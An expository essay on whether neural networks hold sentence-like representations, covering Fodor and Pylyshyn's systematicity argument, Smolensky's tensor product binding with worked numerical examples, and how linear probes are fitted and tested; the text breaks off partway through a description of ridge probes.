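# Distributed and Sentence-like Representations in Neural Networks, and How Probes Test for Them

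## Vectors, sentences and the dispute between them

A neural network, artificial or biological, consists of many simple elements that signal one another, and its state at any moment is a long list of numbers. Human thought seems to be structured differently. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats, and the two thoughts appear to share their parts, as the two sentences do. Since the 1970s philosophers and cognitive scientists have disagreed about whether a thinking system needs something like sentences inside it, and whether a list of numbers could hold the structure of a sentence without being arranged like one. For decades they argued mostly from facts about human psychology. Artificial networks have made part of the question testable, because researchers can read every number inside them, fit small statistical models called probes that predict what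 the numbers stand for, and change the numbers to observe the effects.

### Networks as lists of numbers

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit holds one number, its activation value, and is linked to other units by connections of different strengths, called weights. To compute a unit's value, the network multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's values are computed from those of the layer before.

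The activation of a layer is the vector, or list of numbers, that it computes for a given input. A layer with three units might have the activation (2, 5, 1), which we can picture as an arrow from the origin of a three-dimensional space to that point. A direction is the way an arrow points, whatever its length, so (2, 5, 1) and (4, 10, 2) share a direction. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction. To compute it, we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. For the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, the activation (2, 5, 1) gives 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The activation (4, 7, −3) gives 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0 because its arrow, though longer, is at right angles to the direction. If the network marked plural nouns along this direction, we could read the mark by taking the dot product. Real activations often have thousands of numbers,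 but the arithmetic is the same.

A transformer language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer then updates each token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it. This produces one vector per token per layer, so a text of ten tokens in a model of forty layers yields four hundred vectors. By the later layers, the vector for "dogs" in "cats chase dogs" can also carry information about the cats and the chasing.

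Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe two ways such vectors can stand for things. A local code uses one unit for each item. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. In a companion chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe a small network that uses a local code to store facts about two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each gang member has his own unit, connected to units for his age, occupation and so on. When the units for "Shark" and "in his twenties" are switched on, activity spreads to the unit for Ken, the only man who fits, and from there to his name and other properties. A distributed code would have no single unit for Ken and would represent him by a pattern that exists only while it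 is active.

A representation's content is what it means, and its format is the kind of structure that carries that meaning. "The church is north of the bridge" and a map with a church symbol above a bridge symbol have much the same content in different formats. The format limits what one can do with a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* points out that maps do not seem to support logical operations. Adding "not" to a sentence produces another sentence, but the negation of a map is not a map.

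### The language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the case for inner sentences its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). The idea is medieval, and William of Ockham worked it out systematically around 1323. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued that the only remotely plausible models in psychology were computational and that computation needs a medium with the structure of a language, so psychologists were provisionally committed to such a medium. On this hypothesis, someone who believes that whales are mammals stands in a certain relation to an inner sentence with that meaning, and someone who hopes so stands in a different relation to the same sentence. The inner language is not English, and introspection does not reveal it.

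On this view, a system of representations is sentence-like when it has both a combinatorial syntax and a compositional semantics. In a combinatorial syntax, symbols are either simple or compound, and the parts of a compound, called constituents, are themselves symbols. In "John ran and Mary jumped", "John ran" is a constituent, but "ran and Mary" is not, because it means nothing by itself. In a compositional semantics, the meaning of a compound depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differ in meaning only because their parts are arranged differently.

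The processes that work on the symbols respond to syntax, meaning that they apply to a symbol because of its form. A rule might take any symbol of the form "P and Q" and produce P. The same rule works on "A and B" and on "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", whatever the letters stand for. Logicians had already found rules of this kind that never lead from truths to a falsehood, and Alan Turing had shown that a machine can follow such rules. Together, these results suggest how a physical object could reason sensibly without an interpreter inside it who understands the symbols.

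Nearly everyone agrees that the thought that it is cold and wet has the thought that it is cold as a part. The language of thought hypothesis adds a claim about the mental state itself, which is that when someone has the compound thought, a representation of "it is cold" occurs in them as a constituent of the larger representation. This doesn't follow from the fact that thoughts are complex. It also doesn't require anything in the head that looks like writing, since sentences can be encoded in Morse code or the positions of electrical switches.

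### The argument of 1988

By the mid-1980s a rival programme, connectionism, proposed to model the mind with networks of simple units in place of symbol-processing machines. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that it could not succeed as a theory of thinking. They did not accuse connectionists of doing without representations, since both sides believed in those. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

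1. Thought is productive and systematic, and this is no accident but a general fact about minds.
2. A theory of how the mind is built has to explain that fact.
3. Representations with constituents explain it, and no other known account does.
4. If a network lacks such representations, it leaves the fact unexplained.
5. If a network has them, it is a way of building a symbol system, and the psychological theory is still the theory of symbols.

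Productivity is the capacity to think an unlimited number of different thoughts. A person can think of John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory and patience. A finite brain cannot hold a separate simple symbol for each of these, but a finite stock of symbols and rules for combining them would generate them all. Connectionists doubted that people have an unlimited capacity, since they soon get lost in nested sentences such as "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory, and that other nested sentences are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they recognised that the argument from productivity depends on idealising away limits such as memory, which an opponent can refuse to do, so they rested their case on systematicity instead.

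Systematicity means that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where someone could memorise one line without knowing the next. They extend the claim to animals, betting that no creature can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not learn the reverse. They find the same pattern in reasoning, where anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went".

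This is what we would expect if thoughts have constituents. The thought that cats chase dogs and the thought that dogs chase cats have the same parts, so a mind that can think one can think the other. Now take a network with one node for "A and B" and another for "A", connected so that activity in the first excites the second. The network makes the inference from "A and B" to "A", but only the labels have parts. The node for "A" is not part of the node for "A and B", so a designer could include the "A and B" node without the other. The same is true if each node is really a pattern over many units.

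Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that giving the network features such as "John-as-lover" and "Mary-as-beloved" would not supply the structure. Only the spelling of the labels connects "John-as-lover" with "John-as-beloved", so the link between the two thoughts remains unexplained. They accept that one could choose to build only systematic networks, but argue that this choice would not explain why nature produces only systematic minds.

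The argument is about how to explain systematicity, and it depends on the premise that constituents are the only explanation available. It does not show that networks cannot be systematic. Some critics have questioned how systematic people really are. Others, including Chater and Oaksford (1990) in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure in networks. For anyone studying a particular trained network, the argument supports a more modest and more useful conclusion than the one intended. Systematic behaviour is a reason to look for reusable parts, and gaps in that behaviour are a reason to doubt that the network has them.

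### The connectionist case

Connectionists were impressed by other facts about minds, and above all by learning. McClelland and colleagues explain the principle with a network of eight units, four for the sight of an object and four for its smell. The sight of a rose is the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) and its smell is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Each time sight and smell occur together, every connection between the two groups changes in proportion to the product of the values at its ends. After enough repetitions the sight alone produces the smell. The same connections can store a second pair, the sight and smell of a steak, without disturbing the first, because the dot product of the two sight patterns is zero. No one writes a rule or files a record anywhere; the knowledge lies in the weights. (This learning rule stores the pairs correctly only when the patterns are unrelated, and the researchers already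 had better ones.)

A larger network of the same type learned English past tenses from examples. It then added "-ed" to verbs that were not in those examples, and at one stage produced "camed" for "came", as young children do. McClelland and colleagues concluded that behaviour in keeping with a rule does not require a stored rule. This counts less against the language of thought than it seems to, since Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that the rules of thinking must be stored in the thinker. On their view, the sentences that the rules work on must be explicit.

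The second attraction of distributed representations is that learning about one thing generalizes to similar things. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do. In the scheme of Hinton and colleagues, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, so learning that changes the effects of the chimpanzee pattern automatically changes the effects of every similar pattern. With one unit per species, the designer has to add a separate process to transfer what was learned from one unit to another.

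Distributed codes also lose accuracy gradually when damaged, a property known as graceful degradation. If one value in the rose pattern drops to zero, every smell unit still moves in the right direction, at three-quarters of its former strength. Hinton and colleagues tested the effect of damage on a network that had learned arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words, using a middle layer in which each unit served many words. It gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one unit from the middle layer did not wipe out any word, but slightly raised the error rate for several. In 10,000 tests after such damage, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Heavier damage, with random noise on the connections, cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned much faster than it had first learned, and it also improved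 on words that the experimenters had left out of the retraining.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought most of this was irrelevant. They argued that resistance to damage depends on how a system stores its symbols, and that a symbol-processing machine could spread each symbol over a wide area of memory. They seem to be right about damage. Similarity is harder to dismiss, because a distributed code also places related items near each other, and what the network learns about an item follows from its position. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that practically any theory of the mind implies some measure of distance between representations, and that the real issue is whether the measure is correct. Deciding that requires experiments.

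### Two questions, four kinds of code

The two camps were closer on one point than their polemics suggest. Hinton and colleagues present distributed representations as a way of building the structured schemes of artificial intelligence, with useful properties of its own, and warn against seeing them as an alternative. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise insist that having many physical parts is different from having meaningful ones. Whether a representation is distributed depends on how many units stand for an item and how many items share a unit. It is sentence-like if it consists of reusable parts whose arrangement fixes the meaning of the whole. A representation can have either property without the other, or both.

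The traffic light is local because each message has its own lamp, and it is not sentence-like because the lamps do not combine into further messages. The rose network is distributed, since its pattern for the sight of a rose extends over four units. But it is not sentence-like either, because no part of the pattern has a meaning that could recur in another thought. Even if single units did stand for features, so that the pattern for "cup" included a unit for "has a handle", the pattern would not be a sentence. It would resemble a definition, and a word does not contain its definition as a part, just as "bachelor" does not contain "unmarried man".

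A code can be both local and sentence-like. One example is a row of identical panels, each with one lamp for every word in the vocabulary. "Cats chase dogs" is stored by lighting the "cats" lamp on the first panel, "chase" on the second and "dogs" on the third. The code is local because each word has its own lamp. If a machine reads every panel in the same way and takes account of their order, the code is also sentence-like, with reusable parts and a grammar.

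An ordinary computer running a logic program uses a code that is both distributed and sentence-like. It stores each letter of a formula as a pattern of eight bits, and each bit is used in encoding many different letters. The program can still split "P and Q" into its parts and write down P. Someone who inspected the memory one bit at a time would not find P, and might well conclude, wrongly, that the machine contained no sentences.

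## How a vector can carry a sentence, and what each view predicts

A computer stores each letter of a formula in its own location, so anyone who knows the layout can find it. A neural network often has to fit a whole sentence into one vector, where every word may affect every number. In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out how a network could do this and still preserve each word's position. His method uses only multiplication and addition, and vectors of two numbers are enough to illustrate it.

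### Why adding fails and multiplying works

Suppose a network represents cats by the vector (1, 2) and dogs by (3, 1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add them, which gives (4, 3). That is enough if the task depends only on which animals a sentence mentions. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both produce (4, 3), and no later layer can recover which animal is chasing. Adding a vector for "chase" would not help, because it would change both sums by the same amount.

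This is a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space and combine them by addition. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that a plain sum of concepts is also the same for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". A network has to record which filler (an element such as cats) goes with which role (a position such as subject). Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

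If every combination had its own vector, with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, the two sentences would have different sums. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected this proposal in the case of "John-as-lover", because only the labels connect the vectors for the same word in different roles. A network with 50,000 words and 20 roles would also need a million vectors, and it would have to learn each of them from examples of that word in that role.

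Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives each role a vector too. Let subject be (1, 1) and object be (1, −1). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role and arrange the results in a grid, called the tensor product of the two vectors. For cats as subject, the first row is 1 × (1, 1), which is (1, 1), and the second is 2 × (1, 1), which is (2, 2). Adding up the grids for all the pairs gives the tensor product representation of the sentence. Leaving out the verb for now, the two sentences come out like this, with each grid written row by row:

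| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject grid | cats: (1, 1), (2, 2) | dogs: (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Object grid | dogs: (3, −3), (1, −1) | cats: (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum of the grids | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |
| Plain sum of the words | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

In a network, each number in the grid would be the activation of one unit, which multiplies one number from the filler by one from the role. The lamp panels described earlier are a special case of this scheme. If cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the grid has one unit for each word in each position, and "cats chase dogs" switches on two of them. With other vectors, the scheme spreads every word over many units.

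### Reading a word back out

To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we take the dot product of each row of its grid with (0.5, 0.5). The first row gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. This step, called unbinding, works because the dot product of (0.5, 0.5) with the subject vector is 1 and with the object vector is 0, so anything bound to the object role adds nothing to the result. Using (0.5, −0.5) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

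Unbinding is a linear probe. The grid written as a single list is (4, −2, 3, 1), and the first number of the subject's vector is a weighted sum of that list with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Other weights can answer a yes-or-no question. The weights (−0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0.3) give 1 for "cats chase dogs" and 0 for "dogs chase cats", so they detect whether cats are the subject. We could calculate these weights because we chose the vectors. In a trained network, researchers don't know the vectors in advance, so they have to fit the weights to labelled examples.

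We would therefore expect a probe to find the subject if a network used tensor products, but also if it had an unrelated vector for every combination, because the probe could learn the direction for cats-as-subject. The two cases differ for words that have never occurred as a subject before. With tensor products, the weights (0.5, 0.5) recover these words too, whereas unrelated vectors for the other combinations can't be used to predict the missing one.

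Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles. If we add a verb, with chase as (0, 2) and the verb role as (1, 0), the grid for "cats chase dogs" becomes (4, −2), (5, 1). Unbinding the subject now gives (1, 3) instead of (1, 2) because the verb adds an error. But (1, 3) is still closer to cats than to dogs or chase, so a system that picks the nearest known word gets the right answer. Role vectors with three numbers would remove the error. The same scheme can therefore be an exact symbol system or a slightly inexact one, depending on how many numbers its role vectors have.

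Whole structures can also serve as fillers. In *Language of Thought*, Aydede (1997) describes how a network could represent "John loves Mary". It first binds "loves" and "Mary" to their positions, adds the results to get the predicate, and then binds the whole predicate to a role in the sentence. It could then use this sentence as one half of "John loves Mary and Mike hates John". In principle this gives a finite network the kind of nesting that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but the grids grow quickly. If each word is a vector of 1,000 numbers and each role is a vector of 10, a simple sentence takes 10,000 numbers, a sentence inside it takes 100,000, and one more level takes a million.

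### Shorter codes and the passive network

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, dating from 1991, keep the vector at its original length by adding the numbers along the grid's diagonals. For "cats chase dogs", the grid (4, −2), (3, 1) gives 4 + 1 = 5 and −2 + 3 = 1, so the sentence becomes (5, 1). "Dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 5). The two sentences still have different vectors, and neither vector is longer than the one for a single word. But this method loses information. Two numbers are too few to recover both words, and even with vectors of hundreds of numbers, unbinding yields a noisy copy that the system has to match against a list of known words.

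Plate's method is one of a family called vector symbolic architectures, which bind fillers to roles by some kind of multiplication and combine the pairs by addition. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major members of the family amount to a tensor product followed by a fixed linear transformation. The sums along the diagonals are an example of such a transformation. An experiment that finds tensor products in a trained network, like those described in a later section, has therefore found some member of the family but doesn't show which one.

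A network can also learn its own compression. Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, takes three vectors as input, passes them through a middle layer the size of one vector, and learns to reproduce all three as output. Since everything passes through the middle layer, the pattern there must contain enough information to rebuild the input. That pattern can then be used as one of the three inputs, which lets the network encode nested structures.

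Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes a 1990 experiment that used such codes to test whether a network can work on a compressed sentence directly. A RAAM with a middle layer of 13 units learned to encode 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". The active sentences were made from five choices for each of three slots. A second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, whereas a network that had merely memorised the 75 training pairs would have failed. A network trained in the opposite direction did equally well.

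No step in this procedure decoded the active sentence into words, rearranged them and encoded the result. Chalmers concluded that the network used the structure of the sentences without extracting their parts, which no ordinary symbol-processing program does. The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The second network had a middle layer that could, in principle, have separated the words and put them back together. The test was also fairly easy. The test sentences were new, but with 75 of the 125 sentences in the training set, training had almost certainly included every word in every position. The RAAM, moreover, had been trained on all the sentences, and it generalised poorly when trained on only a sample of them. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this weakness to the vectors chosen for the individual words and reports that a better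 choice removed it.

### Parts that are present and parts that are recoverable

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. The word "cats", for example, occurs every time someone writes "cats chase dogs". But a network that holds the grid (4, −2), (3, 1) holds only the sum, and does not also hold (1, 2). Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts that do not occur cannot cause anything, so no process in the network could respond to them. In their view, a tensor product might represent the structure of a sentence, as a diagram can, without having that structure.

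The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought this conflated two styles of compositionality. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, he connects one with symbolic models and the other with connectionist ones. In the symbolic style, which he calls concatenative, a compound literally contains its parts. In the functional style, the parts need not occur in the compound, but there are reliable ways of building it from them and of getting them back. Logicians have long used functional codes. Suppose cats is 1 and dogs is 2, and a sentence is encoded as 2 to the power of the subject times 3 to the power of the object. "Cats chase dogs" is then 2 × 9 = 18, and "dogs chase cats" is 4 × 3 = 12. No part of the numeral 18 stands for cats, but factorising 18 recovers both words and their order.

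Van Gelder took this to show that connectionists could have compositional representations while rejecting the language of thought. Aydede disagrees. A logic of "and", "or" and "not" can be defined without choosing a notation, provided that different sentences have different forms and a procedure can recover the parts of each compound. Writing the parts side by side is one notation among many. To process a compound correctly, a mechanism needs access to physical properties that determine what kind of compound it is and what its parts are. Aydede holds that if a vector has such properties and the network's operations respond to them, the network has a language of thought, though possibly a new and surprising kind.

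Aydede seems to be right about the definition, since none of the original arguments for the language of thought depends on symbols standing side by side. But the condition about the network's operations is hard to meet. A researcher may be able to recover a word from a vector even if the network itself never uses the vector that way. Aydede did not claim that any network of the time met the condition, but he pointed out that Fodor and McLaughlin had mostly asked how else structure could have effects and had not shown that no network could meet it.

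They also argued, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had, that connectionism permits unsystematic networks as well as systematic ones, and so doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. Chalmers answered that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. On this view, connectionists need to explain why development reliably leads to the right wiring, and Chalmers admitted that in 1993 they had no such explanation. Researchers can now investigate this question for artificial networks by training many of them and seeing which structures appear.

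### Three positions on symbols in networks

Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks allows psychology to do without symbols. David Rumelhart and James McClelland defended a view of this kind with their model of the English past tense. They were not clear-cut eliminativists, since they also saw distributed representations as a way of building structured schemes. The philosopher Paul Churchland reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience, and denied that a mature science of the brain would have any use for sentence-like beliefs. For an eliminativist, a symbolic description may often fit what a network does, but it only loosely summarizes a process that works differently.

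Fodor, Pylyshyn and the psychologist Gary Marcus are implementationalists. They hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. The network would then implement the psychological theory, roughly as a computer's circuits implement the program it runs.

Smolensky defends an intermediate position called limitivism, on which networks approximate symbol systems in practice and match them exactly only in the limit. Newtonian mechanics relates to quantum mechanics in a similar way, describing large objects very well but not exactly. Limitivists, unlike eliminativists, think symbols are needed to explain what a network does, but they expect deviations that the symbolic theory does not predict. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, favour this view but leave open which limit is relevant. It might be unlimited training, unlimited size or the absence of noise. They also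 suggest that the deviations may be useful, for example by letting a network combine strict rules with information about what is typical.

On Aydede's account, a network could have a language of thought without implementing a symbol system. To implement a program, such as one written in Pascal, a machine needs a precise and complete mapping from the program's elements to its own. A network could have constituents and respond to them without such a mapping. The limitivist's network might therefore have a language of thought in Aydede's sense, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of it would be only approximately true.

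### Six marks of a language of thought

Someone who wants to look for a language of thought needs to know what would count as finding one. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, offer six marks:

1. Discrete constituents. We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
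2. Role-filler independence. The role of agent is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and John is the same symbol in both.
3. Predicate-argument structure. The system applies a predicate to an argument to form something true or false, as in "John smokes". A single unit that stands for the whole fact does not qualify.
4. Logical operators. There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", so that a process can go from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", whatever A and B are.
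5. Inferential promiscuity. The system can use its representations in inferences automatically, without the help of English or any other natural language.
6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, without specifying a shape or colour.

None of these is strictly necessary, and other formats may share some of them. The hypothesis is that they tend to occur together, so finding two or three in some part of the mind makes the others more likely. The three philosophers leave systematicity and productivity off the list because they regard them as good evidence for a language of thought but not as part of what it is. They allow that some languages of thought may lack full systematicity.

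In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, their reply to critics, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum say they are unsure whether the six marks define a language of thought or are symptoms of some deeper mechanism, though they lean towards symptoms. If the marks are the definition, any artificial network that has them has a language of thought, but if they are symptoms, a network could show all six because of a different mechanism and not have a language of thought.

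Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also argue that tensor products sacrifice role-filler independence, because the original elements do not keep their identity. In the worked example, cats contributes (1, 1), (2, 2) to the grid as a subject and (1, −1), (2, −2) as an object, so no single pattern appears in both sentences. But the same vector (1, 2) goes into both, the subject vector is the same whether cats or dogs fill the role, and one procedure recovers every filler. Tensor products therefore lack independence if it requires an identical pattern in every context, but have it if it requires that the system can vary fillers and roles separately and by a uniform rule. The second definition seems more useful here, since the uniform rule is what explains systematicity.

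### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Defenders of symbols cited human abilities such as systematicity, productivity and learning from few examples as evidence that people think in symbols. The neural networks of the 1980s mostly lacked these abilities.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that this inference no longer works, because modern networks show similar abilities. Language models can write a proof in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have seen in training. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Networks can also learn artificial grammars from a few examples if they have first practised on many similar learning problems, which is called meta-learning.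 People, meanwhile, are less consistent than ideal symbol systems. Like language models, they judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished several levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it. Griffiths and colleagues accept symbols at the computational level, because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems that a network trained on them has to approximate. They argue that we can infer much less from successful behaviour about the algorithmic level, where the dispute over inner sentences belongs. For example, a calculator and a printed table of sums can both give the right answer to 7 + 5, though only the calculator computes it.

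One might object that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If trained networks have developed internal symbols, their behaviour is no counterexample to the old inference and may even support it. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this possibility and call for research into how the networks produce their behaviour. The objection does not restore the old argument from behaviour, because we cannot tell what the behaviour is evidence for until we have looked inside the networks.

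Failures are no easier to interpret than successes. McCoy and colleagues describe networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. These mistakes do not prove that the networks had no reusable parts, because a network could have compositional codes for the combinations in its training data and no means of extending them to new ones. Word2vec, a program that learns one vector for each word, could fail in a similar way. Some researchers found that its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". Others have disputed the finding, but suppose it is true. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its vector would stay at some arbitrary value, and the program would fail on that word even though its other vectors were arranged systematically.

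### What each view predicts

The three positions are older than the networks now used to test them, so we have to infer what each one predicts. If a network has separate concepts, its code for cats should stay much the same whatever the rest of the sentence is about. If it also binds concepts to roles, a probe for the subject should work whichever concept fills that role. However, a network that had learned a separate vector for each combination of word and role could produce the same findings. To rule this out, researchers can fit the probe or model without any sentences in which cats are the object, then test it on such sentences. Success would show that the network's code for the missing combination follows from the codes for its parts.

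Editing one part of the sentence tests whether the network uses the structure. To change "cats chase dogs" into "cats chase cats", we subtract the grid for dogs as object, (3, −3), (1, −1), and add the grid for cats as object, (1, −1), (2, −2). The sentence grid changes from (4, −2), (3, 1) to (2, 0), (4, 0), so replacing one part changes all four numbers. If the network relies on such parts, it should then behave as if it had read "cats chase cats". If it relies on something else, the edit should have no effect or produce nonsense.

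The results may not settle the dispute, because an implementationalist can blame occasional errors on memory or noise, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did with deeply nested sentences, and an eliminativist can accept that symbols roughly describe a network. The pattern of errors therefore matters as much as their number. If the limitivists are right, interference should grow as more pairs share a vector of fixed length, and the network should be more likely to confuse words with similar codes. An implementationalist can explain such errors but has no particular reason to expect them. The table states each view strongly enough that results could contradict it.

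| View | Separate concepts | Binding | Unseen combinations | Edits to one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist | The code for a concept shifts with context and blends into the codes for similar concepts | Word order affects the vector, but no role has a code that stays the same for different fillers | Success falls as combinations become less like those in training | The edit disturbs the rest of the sentence or has no clear effect |
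| Implementationalist | Each concept has a code of its own, which recurs in every context | Each role has one code, whatever fills it | Success is as high as for familiar combinations, apart from limits of memory | The output changes exactly as intended, whichever part one edits |
| Limitivist | Codes are mostly separate and stable, with some overlap | Each role has one approximate code, with more interference in fuller sentences | Success is far higher than separate codes for each pair would allow, but not perfect | The output usually changes as intended, and errors favour similar items |

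## Training a linear probe

Researchers usually start testing these predictions by fitting a linear probe to the activations of a trained network. The probe is a weighted sum, like the one that picked out the subject of "cats chase dogs". The network's own weights stay fixed, so fitting the probe does not change the activations.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. One of their networks, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got the category wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step between. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the layers that feed it, but a weighted sum can extract the category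 from it more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly enough to react.

Untrained layers can also make information easier for a linear probe to read. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

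### From a property to a test

The researcher first defines a property precisely enough to label every input. The choice of labels can determine the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

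Researchers then collect labelled inputs that differ in that property and in little else. If every plural noun in the data names an animal and every singular noun a tool, a probe can succeed by telling animals from tools, without reading number. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a subtler case, in which a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words. If researchers cannot remove another property that predicts the label, they can reverse its correlation with the label in part of the data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this in *The Geometry of Truth* when they looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned was 0.85, but it was −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. Probes fitted to both sets transferred better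 to other datasets, mainly because they were more accurate on other negated statements.

The researcher also has to choose a token and a layer. The token must come late enough in the text for its vector to reflect everything relevant, so many studies use the final punctuation mark. Marks and Tegmark preferred it to the last word because the last word's vectors sometimes clustered by word, so that statements ending in "China" were close together whether true or false. The best layer depends on the property. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the token itself most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle, while *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes for truth are most accurate in the middle layers. A researcher who tries every layer needs to choose the best one using data separate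 from the test data, or its test score will partly reflect luck.

The researcher then runs the inputs through the network, records the chosen activations, fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, used 70% of each dataset for fitting and 30% for testing. Success on new sentences from the same dataset shows that the probe has not merely memorised its examples. But any accidental cue in the fitting sentences is probably in the test sentences too, so a harder test uses inputs that differ in kind, such as sentences with a new topic, construction or language.

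### Three ways to fit the weights

The simplest probe can be worked out by hand. Suppose a layer has two units. Two inputs with the property (class A) produce the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two without it (class B) produce (0, 1) and (1, 3). The class means are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 2). A difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, uses the first minus the second as its weights:

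w = μ_A − μ_B = (2, −1)

The dot products of the class A points with w are 3 and 5, and both class B points give −1. We can set the threshold at 1.5, the dot product of w with the point halfway between the means, (1.5, 1.5). All four points then fall on the correct side. Many studies first subtract the average activation from every vector, which moves the threshold to zero.

A logistic probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

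p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation and b is a constant. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1.5, the point (2, 1) has a probability of 0.82 of belonging to class A, and (0, 1) has a probability of 0.08. Training adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for each example in class A and −log(1 − p) for each example in class B. An example's loss is large when the probe gives its correct class a low probability. Most researchers add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that the probe does not use extreme weights to fit a few unusual examples.

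A ridge probe also penalises large weights, but it minimises squared errors and needs only one calculation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used this version to identify words and their inflections:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

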